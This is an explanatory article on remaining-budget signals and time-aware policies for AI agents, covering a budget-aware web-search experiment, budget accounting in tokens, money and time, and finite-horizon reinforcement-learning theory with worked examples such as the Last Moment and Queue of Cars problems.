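# Remaining-budget signals and time-aware policies for AI agents

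## What is a remaining-budget signal?

A remaining-budget signal is information in an AI agent's input about how much of a limited resource the agent has left. An agent here is a program that works towards a goal by taking one action after another. Its budget is a limit on the steps, units of text, calls to outside tools, seconds or money it can use. Developers set such limits because an agent that gets stuck can otherwise run for a very long time, but they don't always mention the limit in the agent's input.

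Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a web-search agent built on Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro with and without a remaining-budget signal. The questions came from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer. For each question, the agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages, and the run stopped when it gave an answer or used up either allowance. One version of the agent had nothing in its input that tracked its usage, while the other saw a short block of text after every tool result listing the number of searches and pages used and remaining.

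The agent answered 12.6% of the questions correctly without the counter and 14.6% with it. That gain is modest, given a spread of about 1.2 points on each figure over three runs. The counter may not account for all of it, because the second version also included written advice on how to search when the budget was high, middling or low. More strikingly, the agent without the counter made about 14 searches per question whether the limit was 100 or 30. It reached the lower limit on fewer than one question in ten. On the rest, it stopped when it had something that looked like an answer, or when it seemed stuck, with most of its allowance unused.

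### Policies, observations and episodes

The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory guide, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. A person can write the rule or a program can learn it. The search agent's policy is the language model together with its instructions. The state is a complete description of the situation, and an observation is the description the agent receives, which may be partial. Software around the search agent enforced the limits in both versions, so the number of searches left was always part of the state, but it was part of the observation only in the version with the counter.

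A reward is a number that scores what has just happened. For the search agent, it could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. An episode (or rollout) is one run of an agent on a task, and the return is the reward added up over the episode. The horizon is the number of steps over which results count. With a finite horizon of T steps, the return is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and anything after step T doesn't count. With an infinite horizon, the usual return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

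When an agent has a finite horizon, the return it can expect from a given state depends on how many steps are left. OpenAI notes that the value function, which gives this expected return, must therefore take time as an argument. With an infinite horizon, a state has the same value whenever the agent reaches it.

Suppose the search agent has a plausible answer that it hasn't checked. If it has eighty searches left, checking would use little of its budget. If it has only one left, and one isn't enough to check anything, it may as well answer. A stationary policy, which acts the same way in the same situation regardless of the time, has to treat the two cases alike. A time-aware policy, whose actions can depend on the time or budget left, can check in the first case and answer in the second, but it needs some way to know how much is left.

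### How a language-model agent runs

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its input, reasons in text about what to do next, and either answers or requests a tool call, such as a search. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the input, which the model then reads to begin the next turn. Developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix. A cap of two turns would have ended this run before the edit, and a cap of three would have ended it after the fix but before the final answer.

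Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while working towards its answer, and providers charge for them as output. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists it as one million tokens for most of the company's current models.

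A language-model agent observes only what is in its context window, so it can lose the evidence of its own spending. Liu and colleagues, for example, discarded all but the latest tool result to keep the input short. On some older models, Anthropic removes the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, although the developer has already paid for it.

### What an agent can count for itself

*Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes limits on turns, messages, tokens, cost and two kinds of time. Without help, an agent could keep track of some of these much better than others.

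| Budget | What uses it up | What the agent can work out without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or turns | Each pass through the loop | An exact count, while the record stays in its context window |
| Tool calls | Each search, page visit or command | The same, if it knows how the software counts a batch of searches |
| Tokens | Text generated, and often text read | A rough estimate, which depends on the counting rule |
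| Money | Tokens and tool calls, at their prices | Little, without the prices and the token counts |
| Wall-clock time | Generating, running tools, waiting | Its own generating time, roughly; waiting time not at all |

Even if an agent can count what it has used, it also needs to know the limit to calculate what is left.

Tokens are an awkward unit for a language model's budget because there are several reasonable ways to count them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* works through a security audit that takes three requests to the model. The model generates 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 tokens of tool results. Because the developer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, the input totals about 20,800 tokens. Counting only output gives 15,000 tokens. Anthropic's rule, which counts each new piece of text once, gives 19,000. Counting all input and output gives nearly 36,000.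 Even a model that tracked its own text perfectly could not determine from that alone which rule applied.

A budget in money also depends on the price of each type of token. In a sample price list from UK AISI, a million output tokens from one model cost $10, while a million input tokens re-read from a cache cost 10 cents. The surrounding software can calculate the cost, but only after the tokens are used. Anthropic's agent software calculates the cost of each response after it arrives, so a run can exceed a dollar cap by the price of one response, and by more if helper agents are still working.

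Wall-clock time is the hardest budget for an agent to track. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) expresses elapsed time as the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds each token takes. A model generates text at a fairly steady pace, so if it knew its own speed, it could estimate the time from the length of its output. The formula doesn't work for incoming text, because a user may think for ten minutes and type one line, or paste in a long document in a second, and the model receives only the tokens. It does no computation between requests. Tool calls can also hide elapsed time, since a command that runs for an hour and prints "done" leaves the same text as one that takes a moment. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) calls agents in this condition "temporally blind" and traces poor decisions about tool use to it. An agent with a command line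 can use a tool call to look up the time, but it also needs the starting time and the deadline to work out how much of its budget remains.

A time budget may count only part of the clock time. For example, the working-time limit that UK AISI describes leaves out time spent waiting for a model connection or for a person to approve an action, so a run can last much longer than its limit.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts budgets by where the resources are used. An internal budget covers the tokens a model uses in its own reasoning. An external budget covers the resources its actions commit, such as money, weeks or warehouse space. A purchasing agent can commit to a year's stock in a few dozen tokens, so a token counter would not show how much of its external budget it had used. The paper focuses mainly on a further quantity, the amount the task still needs. No counter supplies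 this amount, so an agent with twenty searches left must still judge whether they are enough.

### Forms of the signal

The signal can give the time used or the time left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) points out that the time used is enough if the limit never varies, and that the agent could then measure it from the start of the episode. With a fixed limit of T steps, step t always leaves T − t, so an agent can learn from experience what each step number implies. If the limit varies, the time used no longer determines the time left. For example, an agent that has used 25 searches has 5 left under a limit of 30 but 75 left under a limit of 100. Pardo and colleagues gave their agents the remaining time because it is the more general choice.

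They gave it as a single number scaled to run between −1 and 1, which amounts to a fraction of the whole. The search agent's counter gave plain counts, though the accompanying advice was to change tactics at 70%, 30% and 10% remaining. The better form depends on the decision. A tenth of the budget is three searches in one run and ten in another, so an agent deciding whether it has enough left for a four-search check needs the count. A fraction carries over more easily between tasks of different sizes. Giving the total along with the remaining count provides both the count and the fraction.

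A developer can also state the budget once, at the start, or update it as the agent works. An agent told only the starting budget has to work out what remains, which is feasible for tool calls but nearly impossible for seconds. Some deployed systems do both, giving the total in the opening instructions and the amount left after each tool call.

Budgets also differ in what happens when they run out. The software enforces a hard cap by stopping the agent, while an advisory budget is only a statement in the input. Anthropic describes its task budgets as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and a model may exceed one to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. A separate setting cuts the output off at a fixed length. Enforcement and the signal are independent. In the BrowseComp comparison, both versions of the agent worked under the same hard cap, but only one received a signal about it.

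### Termination and truncation

In reinforcement learning, an episode terminates when the task itself ends it, such as when a walking robot falls over. An episode is truncated when an outside limit cuts it off, such as when a researcher stops a robot mid-stride after 1,000 steps to start a new run.

The distinction first mattered for how learning algorithms calculate value. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state partly from the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. The estimate moves towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward received and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. No state follows a fall, so the target is r alone. The robot could have kept walking after a truncation, so the target should still include the second term. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of the reinforcement-learning toolkit Gymnasium, reports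 that mixing up the two is a common error. Older versions of the toolkit encouraged this error by using one "done" flag for both.

Reaching a time limit can be either a termination or a truncation. If the limit is part of the task, so that only what happens within it counts, the Farama Foundation treats reaching it as a termination and requires the observation to include some representation of the remaining time. If the limit is only a practical convenience, reaching it is a truncation, and the agent's observation contains nothing about the limit. Pardo and colleagues make the same distinction.

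Writers on language-model agents use "truncation" and "termination" more loosely. Lin and colleagues call a run that exceeds its token cap truncated and count it as a failure. UK AISI's software stops a run at its limit and scores whatever exists by then, nearly always as incorrect. In both cases, an agent that runs out of budget fails the task, so by the reinforcement-learning test the limit is part of the task and the ending is a termination. The limit is not part of the task when a developer stops training episodes at fifty turns to save computing power and then deploys the agent without that limit. A countdown during that training would prepare the agent for a deadline it won't have in deployment.

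A remaining-budget signal is relevant when an agent has a real limit, but the agent may still use it badly. An agent with sixty searches left may investigate further, or it may run searches it doesn't need just because they are available. With three left, it may write up its findings, or it may skip a check it still had enough searches to run and submit a guess. When does seeing the remaining budget improve a policy, and when does it make the policy worse?

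## When does the best action depend on the time left?

The best action depends on the time left if an extra step would be worth more after one choice than after another. Mathematicians worked out the theory in the 1950s for problems such as inventory control and investment. It applies to any task that can be modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

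A quiz problem in Bertsekas's *Lecture Slides* (2015), for a course on dynamic programming, shows how the best action can depend on the time left. A contestant chooses the order of the questions, earns a reward for each right answer and is out at the first wrong one. If there is time for all the questions, the best order ranks them by pv/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer and v is the reward. Bertsekas notes that this rule can fail when the number of questions is limited. Suppose an easy question has a reward of 10 and a 90% chance of a right answer, while a hard one has a reward of 50 and a 50% chance. The easy one scores 90 and the hard one 50, so the easy one should come first if there is time for both. That order earns 31.5 on average, against 29.5 for the reverse. But if the contestant may answer only one question, the hard one is the better choice, because it earns 25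 on average and the easy one earns 9.

### Working backwards from the deadline

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, based the subject on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever an agent does first, its remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it has reached. This makes it possible to solve a problem from the end. Let Vₙ(s) be the most reward an agent can expect from state s with n steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to earn, so V₀(s) = 0. For every other n,

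Vₙ(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + E Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and E averages over the states s′ that might follow. V₀ gives V₁, V₁ gives V₂, and so on up to the full horizon. This procedure is backward induction. (Setting V₀ to zero assumes that nothing after the deadline matters, which is false for an agent that leaves half-finished work behind.)

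The calculation also gives the best action for each state at each n, so its solution is a list of rules, one for each number of steps left. Kallenberg, in the survey *Finite State and Action MDPs*, attributes the differences between these rules to the finite horizon alone. The rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every n, and only the last term of the formula changes. With one step left, that term is zero, so the agent should take the action with the highest immediate reward. With more steps left, the agent may do better by giving up some reward now to reach a better state.

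The best action depends on the time left only if an extra step raises the value of some states more than others. If one more step raised the value of every state by 5, the ranking of the actions would not change and the agent could ignore the time left.

Pardo and colleagues give a small example they call the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and each step there gives a reward of −1. The episode lasts T steps. Jumping with n steps left gives a total reward of 1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n, which is 1 on the last step, 0 on the step before and negative any earlier. The best policy is therefore to stay until one step remains and then jump, which matches the result of the recursion.

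A stationary policy can't do this, because state A looks the same on every step. Pardo and colleagues write that the best an agent with such a policy can do is stay put, earning nothing. That is right for three steps or more. With two steps, the agent can do better by jumping with probability one half on each step. It then earns 0.25 on average, because a quarter of the time it stays first and jumps second, but this is still less than an agent that knows the time would earn.

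### Waiting or overtaking

In the Last Moment problem, the agent must take one particular action at one particular moment. Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars is closer to ordinary work, where an agent chooses between a slow, safe method and a fast, risky one. A car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit. Waiting moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

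The version with one slot to go can be worked by hand. Assume that overtaking leaves the car where it was in the remaining 10% of cases. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, a driver who waits either gets through or can still overtake on the last step, so the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the driver should wait. The table continues the calculation for more steps and compares it with the best fixed mixture, a policy that overtakes with the same probability on every step, with that probability tuned for the number of steps.

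| Steps left | Success if the driver waits now | Success if the driver overtakes now | Best fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 90.0% | 99.90% |

(The two middle columns assume that the driver chooses correctly on later steps.)

The gap is largest with three steps, where the time-aware policy fails 5% of the time and the best mixture, which overtakes on about half its steps, fails almost 10%. With one step there is no decision to adapt, and with ten the driver can wait, since ten failures in a row are very unlikely. In this example, a remaining-budget signal helps most when time is short but still allows a choice.

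The right moment to switch also depends on how much work remains. With three steps left, the driver should wait from one slot away, but overtaking is slightly better from two slots away, at 78.4% against 77.0%. Waiting becomes better from two slots away only when four steps are left. So a rule such as "take risks in the last two steps" would be wrong for some positions.

### Budgets that actions spend at different rates

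A step limit falls by one each time the agent acts. Budgets of money or tokens fall by different amounts depending on the action, so the recursion has to carry the remaining budget b in place of n. If action a costs c(s,a), then

V(s,b) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + E V(s′, b − c(s,a)) ]

where the maximum covers only the actions the agent can afford. When every action costs 1, this is the earlier formula again.

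Suppose an agent can look for an answer with a quick lookup, which uses 1 unit of its budget and works 40% of the time, or a deep search, which uses 3 units and works 80% of the time. Each attempt is independent of the others. With 3 units left, one deep search is slightly better than three lookups, which succeed 78.4% of the time. With 2 units left, the agent can't run a deep search, and its best option is two lookups, which succeed 64% of the time. Now suppose two agents each start with 6 units and fail twice. The first made two lookups and has 4 units left, while the second made a lookup and a deep search and has 2. A step counter would show the same number for both, even though only the first agent has enough budget left for a deep search.

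An agent often doesn't know how much of its budget an action will use until it has taken the action. Its expected-value calculation then has to average over the amount used as well as the next state. If a final report takes 2,000 tokens half the time and 4,000 the other half, an agent that starts writing with 3,000 left under a hard cap will fail to finish half its reports. The agent may therefore be right to stop searching earlier than it would if it planned for the average report length.

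When the best decision depends on something outside the state, the remedy is to add it to the state, which Bertsekas calls state augmentation. This makes the problem larger. For example, a thousand states with a hundred budget levels require computing 100,000 values.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have also studied budgets as constraints. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a reward and a separate cost, and the agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit β. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, point out that β must be set before training and can't be changed afterwards. A budgeted process, which they take from earlier work by Boutilier and Lu, removes that restriction by giving the policy β as an input and requiring it to do well for every β in a range.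 At each step, the policy chooses both an action and the allowance it will carry into the next step. Carrara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving, using cost to represent risk. They could not prove that their calculation always converges, though it did in their experiments.

Their limit applies to the expected cost (with later costs discounted), so a single run may exceed it. If one action costs 2 on average, a better one costs 6 and the limit β is 3, the best policy can be to take the expensive action a quarter of the time. That would suit a developer who cares about the average bill over a thousand runs. But if software stops the agent at 3 units, every run in which it picks the expensive action would fail, so that agent needs the recursion in b instead.

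### When the agent can ignore the clock

The simplest case is a task with no end. Bellman called the infinite process "fictitious" but useful for mathematical purposes, because n drops out of the equation. With a discount factor γ below 1, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Kallenberg reports that an optimal stationary policy always exists in this setting when there are finitely many states and actions. Textbooks still treat finite-horizon and discounted infinite-horizon models separately. For example, Puterman and Chan (2026) give them separate chapters in *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning*.

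Few real agents run for ever, but many could stop at any moment. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent always receives r₁. It receives r₂ only if the run survives once, which has probability γ, and r₃ only if it survives twice, which has probability γ². The expected total is therefore

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

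which is the discounted return. Shwartz (2021), in *Death and Discounting*, accordingly treats the discount factor as a model of a random lifetime. With γ = 0.99 the average run lasts 100 steps, and an agent that has already survived 500 steps can still expect 100 more. The time used tells it nothing. The chance of ending can even vary from state to state, as it does when a robot is more likely to fall on ice, and a stationary policy can still be optimal. What matters is that the chance does not depend on the clock.

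This makes the *elapsed* time useless, but knowing when the run will end would still help the agent. In the one-slot queue, suppose the episode has a one-in-seven chance of ending after each step. Waiting every time and overtaking every time then both succeed 87.5% of the time, and no policy without further information does better. If a scheduler had drawn the episode's length in advance and included it in the driver's input, the driver could follow the table above and succeed 95% of the time. An agent on a server that may shut down without warning can't have such a signal. If the operator has already fixed the shutdown time, it is random only from the agent's point of view, and telling the agent would help.

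A deadline can also be too far away to affect the best action yet. Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in a discounted problem with a long enough finite horizon, the best first action is one that is also best for the infinite horizon. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains that the term "turnpike" comes from economics and optimal control, where the best path resembles a motorway with ramps at the ends. Piunovskiy (2021) gives a short proof in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, where Δ is the smallest amount by which a wrong action falls short of a right one in any state of the infinite-horizon problem. As the horizon grows, the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon ones. Once every value is within Δ/2 of its limit, the error is too small to make a wrong action look best. So there is a number K such that the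 time left can affect the choice between right and wrong actions only in the last K steps.

The proof also gives a rough upper limit on K. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the error with n steps left is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). For Δ = 0.1, this bound drops below Δ/2 at 51 steps when γ is 0.9, and at 757 when γ is 0.99. The true K is often much smaller, but when γ is close to 1 and the best actions have similar values, an agent may need to account for the time left even when many steps remain.

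When two actions are equally good for the infinite horizon, one of them can still be worse for every finite horizon. In the queue, this happens at a discount factor of exactly 6/7, where waiting and overtaking tie for the infinite horizon but overtaking is better for any finite number of steps. Just above 6/7, waiting is better once enough steps remain, and the number of steps needed grows as the discount factor approaches 6/7. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* proves that almost all finite problems have particular discount factors near which K grows without bound. A designer who gets the discount factor slightly wrong could therefore badly misjudge how far ahead the agent needs to look.

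Without discounting, a turnpike may not exist. Suppose an agent must commit at the start to one of two jobs. One pays 2 on every second step. The other pays 1 on every step, after a single fee of 0.5. The first job earns more over an even number of steps and the second earns more over an odd number, however long the horizon. Piunovskiy's condition for the undiscounted case excludes such alternation by requiring that, as the horizon grows, the value added by one more step approaches the same amount for every state.

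A turnpike theorem covers only actions far from the deadline, but the reward may come at the end. In the Last Moment problem, the best action is to stay at every step except the last, so K is 1, but an agent that always ignored the clock would lose the whole reward. If there are no ties, an ideal agent would do as well with a signal that appeared only for the last K steps as with a countdown from the start.

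Finally, the signal adds no information if the agent's other observations already reveal the time left. An agent that reads a fifty-page document at one page per step, with a limit of fifty steps, can work out the remaining time from the page number. If it can reread or skip pages, the page number alone is not enough.

### When the chance of ending changes

A random ending is equivalent to discounting only if the chance of ending is the same at every stage. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (Iida and Mori, 1996) covers the general case, in which a project may end at any stage and the agent knows only the probabilities. Its equation replaces the single factor γ with a separate factor for each stage, equal to the chance that a project still running at that stage will continue. The best action may therefore depend on the stage number.

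Suppose that in the queue example, the chance of the episode ending after each step is 10% for the first twenty steps and 50% after that. The driver should wait during the first twenty steps and overtake from the twenty-first. The driver doesn't know when the episode will end, but can work out which stage it is in by counting the steps used. Many practical limits follow this pattern. For example, a user who has waited ten minutes for a reply is probably more likely to close the window in the next minute than one who has just asked.

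Iida and Mori construct a case with two states and two actions in which the ending rate changes only once. The best stationary policy in this case is a random mixture, but a policy that changes with the stage does better. *Markov decision processes with exponentially representable discounting* (2009) identifies a class of changing discount factors for which the best policy becomes stationary after some point, though outside that class it may never do so. Chen and Allen (2025) handle changing discount rates in a framework that includes the fixed-deadline problem and the infinite-horizon stationary problem as special cases.

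The best action can depend on the probability of each possible end time, even when the average time left is the same. Iida and Mori also calculated how much stock a shop should order at first when the product may become obsolete at an unknown time. For products that lasted three periods on average, the best first order fell from 8 units to 5 as the standard deviation of the lifetime rose from 0.6 to 1.0 times the mean. The more uncertain lifetimes had a larger chance of ending early, which would leave the shop with unsold goods. An agent told only that its runs last thirty steps on average would likewise not know how likely an early end is.

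### Can more information hurt?

Giving an ideal optimiser the remaining-budget signal can't make its best policy worse, because the optimiser can always choose a policy that ignores the signal. The signal brings no improvement when some policy without it already does as well as the best time-aware policy.

Bertsekas uses a two-game chess match to show how much an observation can help. Timid play usually draws and never wins, while bold play wins less than half the time and otherwise loses. A level score leads to sudden death, where bold play is best (lecture notes, *Finite horizon model*). If timid play draws 90% of the time and bold play wins 45%, a player who must plan both games in advance wins the match at most 42.5% of the time. A player who sees the score and plays timidly only when ahead wins 53.7% of the time, which makes the weaker player the favourite.

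The guarantee depends on several conditions. Reading the signal must not use up the budget or change the task in any other way. Nobody else may change their behaviour because the agent has the signal. The optimiser must know how the signal relates to the true budget, so that it can discount a noisy reading. It must also maximise the same objective the designer uses to judge it. Above all, it must find the best policy in the larger set.

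Learned policies fail the last condition. Training produces some policy from the larger set, and nothing ensures that it is better than the one the same training would have produced without the signal. The larger problem also takes more experience to learn. In the nine-slot queue with up to fifty steps, a table of values has 9 entries without the time and 450 with it, so each entry gets a smaller share of the data. A learned policy may also be used with budgets that never appeared in its training. When a language-model agent reads that it has three searches left, it responds in whatever way its training has made likely, without having solved any recursion for its task.

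Another of Bertsekas's examples shows accurate information making an imperfect planner worse. At each stage the planner can stop, at no cost, or continue. Continuing earns a tenth of a cent each time until the hundredth state, where it costs a dollar. The best policy is to collect the small payments and stop just before the loss. The planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead and wrongly assumes that once it continues, it will keep going for all of them, so it stops as soon as the loss is within that range. It collects all the small payments if it looks one stage ahead, but stops about halfway if it looks fifty ahead, because it treats a loss it could avoid later as one it must avoid now.

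## Should a reinforcement-learning agent be given the time as an input?

A reinforcement-learning agent should usually receive the time left as an input if its task has a real deadline, but not if the limit exists only to keep training episodes short. Knowing the time left lets the agent change its behavior near the deadline. It also affects how well the agent learns, because the agent has to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, and a time limit it can't observe distorts those estimates. This can happen even when the best policy doesn't depend on the time.

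### The cost of adding time to the state

Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, studied tasks with a finite horizon instead of the standard infinite-horizon problem. A designer can handle these tasks with a standard learning algorithm by adding the time to the state. Harada showed that this is inefficient, because the algorithm doesn't use what the designer already knows about the task. In the queue of cars, for example, suppose a driver waits with 30 steps left and moves up one slot. A standard algorithm would update only the value for 30 steps left. But if the traffic doesn't depend on the clock, that one observation is enough to update the values for every number of steps left.

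Harada's algorithm is a version of Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. Pardo and colleagues explain that they could not use the same shortcut because they wanted to cover tasks whose rewards and transitions also change over time. They instead treated the time left as another input. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* (1998) defined another finite-horizon version of Q-learning, but Pardo and colleagues found that later researchers had largely overlooked the question. The popular test tasks had time limits that the agents' observations did not include.

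### How a hidden limit distorts learning

Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the same task, one for each step. Each action moves the agent to the next copy, and an action in the last copy ends the episode. An agent that observes the time knows which copy it is in. The copies all look the same to a time-blind agent, which doesn't observe the time. This is called state aliasing, where different states produce the same observation.

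To an agent that isn't given the time, episodes seem to end at random, with an apparent probability that depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, the episode ends on one in every T visits to that state, whereas it never ends there if the agent always leaves at once. The environment therefore seems to change as the agent's policy changes during training.

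The problem arises in the bootstrapping target, where a time-blind agent uses the same estimate, V(s), however many steps are left. A time-aware agent has a separate estimate, V(s,n), for each number of steps left, n.

| Agent | Target if the episode continues | Target if the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Time-aware | r + γV(s′, n − 1) | r |
| Time-blind | r + γV(s′) | r |

The time-aware agent's targets never conflict, because reaching the limit affects only the estimates for n = 1. The time-blind agent sometimes gets one target and sometimes the other for the same action in the same state, so its estimate settles at an average of the two, which may not be right for any particular time.

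### A gridworld with three steps

Pardo and colleagues studied this in a small grid with two goals, one in the top-right corner with a reward of 50 and one in the bottom-left with a reward of 20. On each step the agent can move to a neighbouring cell, with a penalty of 1, or stay put with no penalty. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. They trained one agent with the time as an input and one without it, using Q-learning with random actions and a discount factor of 0.99, until the values converged.

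A cell next to the large goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 to either agent. For cells further away, the time-blind agent may have one, two or three steps left. Pardo and colleagues count these as equally common, so a third of all moves are the last of the episode and the rest lead on to another step. The time-blind estimate is then

V(s) = ⅔ (−1 + 0.99 × V(best neighbour)) + ⅓ (−1)

which simplifies to −1 + 0.66 × V(best neighbour). Two moves from the goal, this gives −1 + 0.66 × 49, or about 31.3. The next cell gets about 19.7 and the one after that 12.0. The table compares these estimates with the true values, leaving the small goal aside.

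| Moves to the large goal | True value with three steps left | Time-blind estimate | True value with no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

The time-blind agent underestimates the value of cells from which it can reach the goal in time and overestimates the value of the cell from which it can't. An agent four moves from the goal should stay put and earn nothing, but the time-blind agent sets off, is penalized for three moves and runs out of time one cell short. Pardo and colleagues call this a leakage of value to states that are out of reach.

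The best policy in this task doesn't depend on the time left. Every episode starts with three steps, so an agent can head for the closest goal if it is within three moves and otherwise stay where it is. An agent that follows this rule from the start always has enough steps left to reach the goal it is heading for. Q-learning without the time as an input still doesn't find this policy. Monte Carlo methods avoid the leakage because they learn from the complete return of each episode instead of bootstrapping, but a time-blind agent trained with them still can't solve a task such as the Last Moment problem, where the best policy depends on the time.

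### Tests on simulated robots

To see whether this mattered outside small grids, Pardo and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains a policy together with a value estimator, or critic. They tested it on standard control tasks in a physics simulator, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. They reported 19 tasks in the conference paper but 9 in a later revision. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, except in one task with a limit of 50. One version of PPO received only the usual observation, and the other also received the scaled time left. They trained each version ten times per task, with the same ten random seeds.

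The time-aware version did better on several tasks, by an amount that depended on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often improved at the same rate at first, and then the time-blind one levelled off, as happened with the simulated walker and humanoid. A robot that falls over after fifty steps never reaches the time limit, but as it gets better at staying up, more of its episodes run to the limit and the conflicting targets become more common. With γ = 1, the time-blind version often got drastically worse during training.

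Discounting greatly reduces the effect of remaining time on value early in a long episode. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. Without discounting, its current pose is worth 1,000 at the start of an episode and 10 when ten steps remain, so any single estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. With γ = 0.99, the same pose is worth about 100 at the start, 99 with 460 steps left, 63 with 100 left and 10 with ten left. A single estimate of about 100 is therefore nearly right for the first half of the episode. In the pole-balancing task, Pardo and colleagues found that the time-aware critic learned this decline in value, while the time-blind critic slowly learned a constant.

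The time input improved the agent's behaviour as well as its value estimates. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to hop forward and then throw itself towards the end of the course just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive adds distance, and the fall loses no reward because the episode is over. The time-blind agent did not learn to dive, and with γ = 1 it learned to stand still and collect the bonus.

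Giving an agent the time doesn't settle how it should weigh rewards at different times. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared two agents on 50 Atari games, where both received the time step as an input. Both used general discounting, in which later rewards need not shrink by the same factor at every step. An agent that discounts this way may prefer the larger of two distant rewards, then switch to the smaller one as the smaller one gets close. One agent's discounting allowed these reversals, while the other's kept its preferences consistent over the episode. The consistent agent scored higher in 33 of the 50 games, with three runs per game.

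### Why agents often manage without a clock

Time-blind agents perform well on many tasks that have time limits, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, as with the five-minute limit in many Atari experiments. The observation may contain clues to the time, such as the distance a robot has covered at a steady speed. The agent may rarely meet the same state at different times, so there is little aliasing. Or the discount factor may be low enough to hide the conflict.

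An agent with memory may be able to keep track of time on its own. Many systems give the policy a stack of recent observations or a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step. Pardo and colleagues accept that this can help, but consider a direct time input simpler. A direct input also makes the policy easier to diagnose, since a researcher can vary it and watch how the actions change.

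If a task always starts in the same state and nothing in it is random, an agent with a clock can learn a fixed sequence of actions indexed by the time and ignore everything else it observes. Pardo and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage, because such a policy can be easier to learn. It would be a poor policy for a robot that someone might push, since after a push the next action in the sequence would no longer fit the robot's position.

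### When the limit exists only for training

Many tasks have no deadline, but researchers cut the training episodes short anyway. A walking robot that restarts every few seconds from a new position meets a wider range of situations than one that walks in a straight line for an hour. In the example above, where each upright step earns 1 and γ is 0.99, a robot that never falls and has no deadline has a value of 100 in every state. If the algorithm treats the time-out as a fall, the target for the last step is 1.

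To fix this, Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the term γV(s′) in the target at time-outs. For the steady robot, the target on the last step becomes 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as on any other step. The value of a state is then the discounted reward up to the cut-off plus the discounted value of the state in which the cut-off occurred. The agent doesn't need a clock, because a state's value no longer depends on when the agent reaches it.

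With this change, the gridworld agent learns the values in the last column of the table and heads for the large goal from every cell, even though no training episode lasts more than three steps. No episode covers the whole route from the cell four moves away from the large goal, so the agent learns that cell's value by combining pieces of different episodes.

Pardo and colleagues then trained Hopper and the two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps and tested them in episodes of up to a million. Agents with partial-episode bootstrapping did much better than standard PPO, which they also trained with 1,000-step episodes for comparison. Even when trained in 200-step episodes, a Hopper with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

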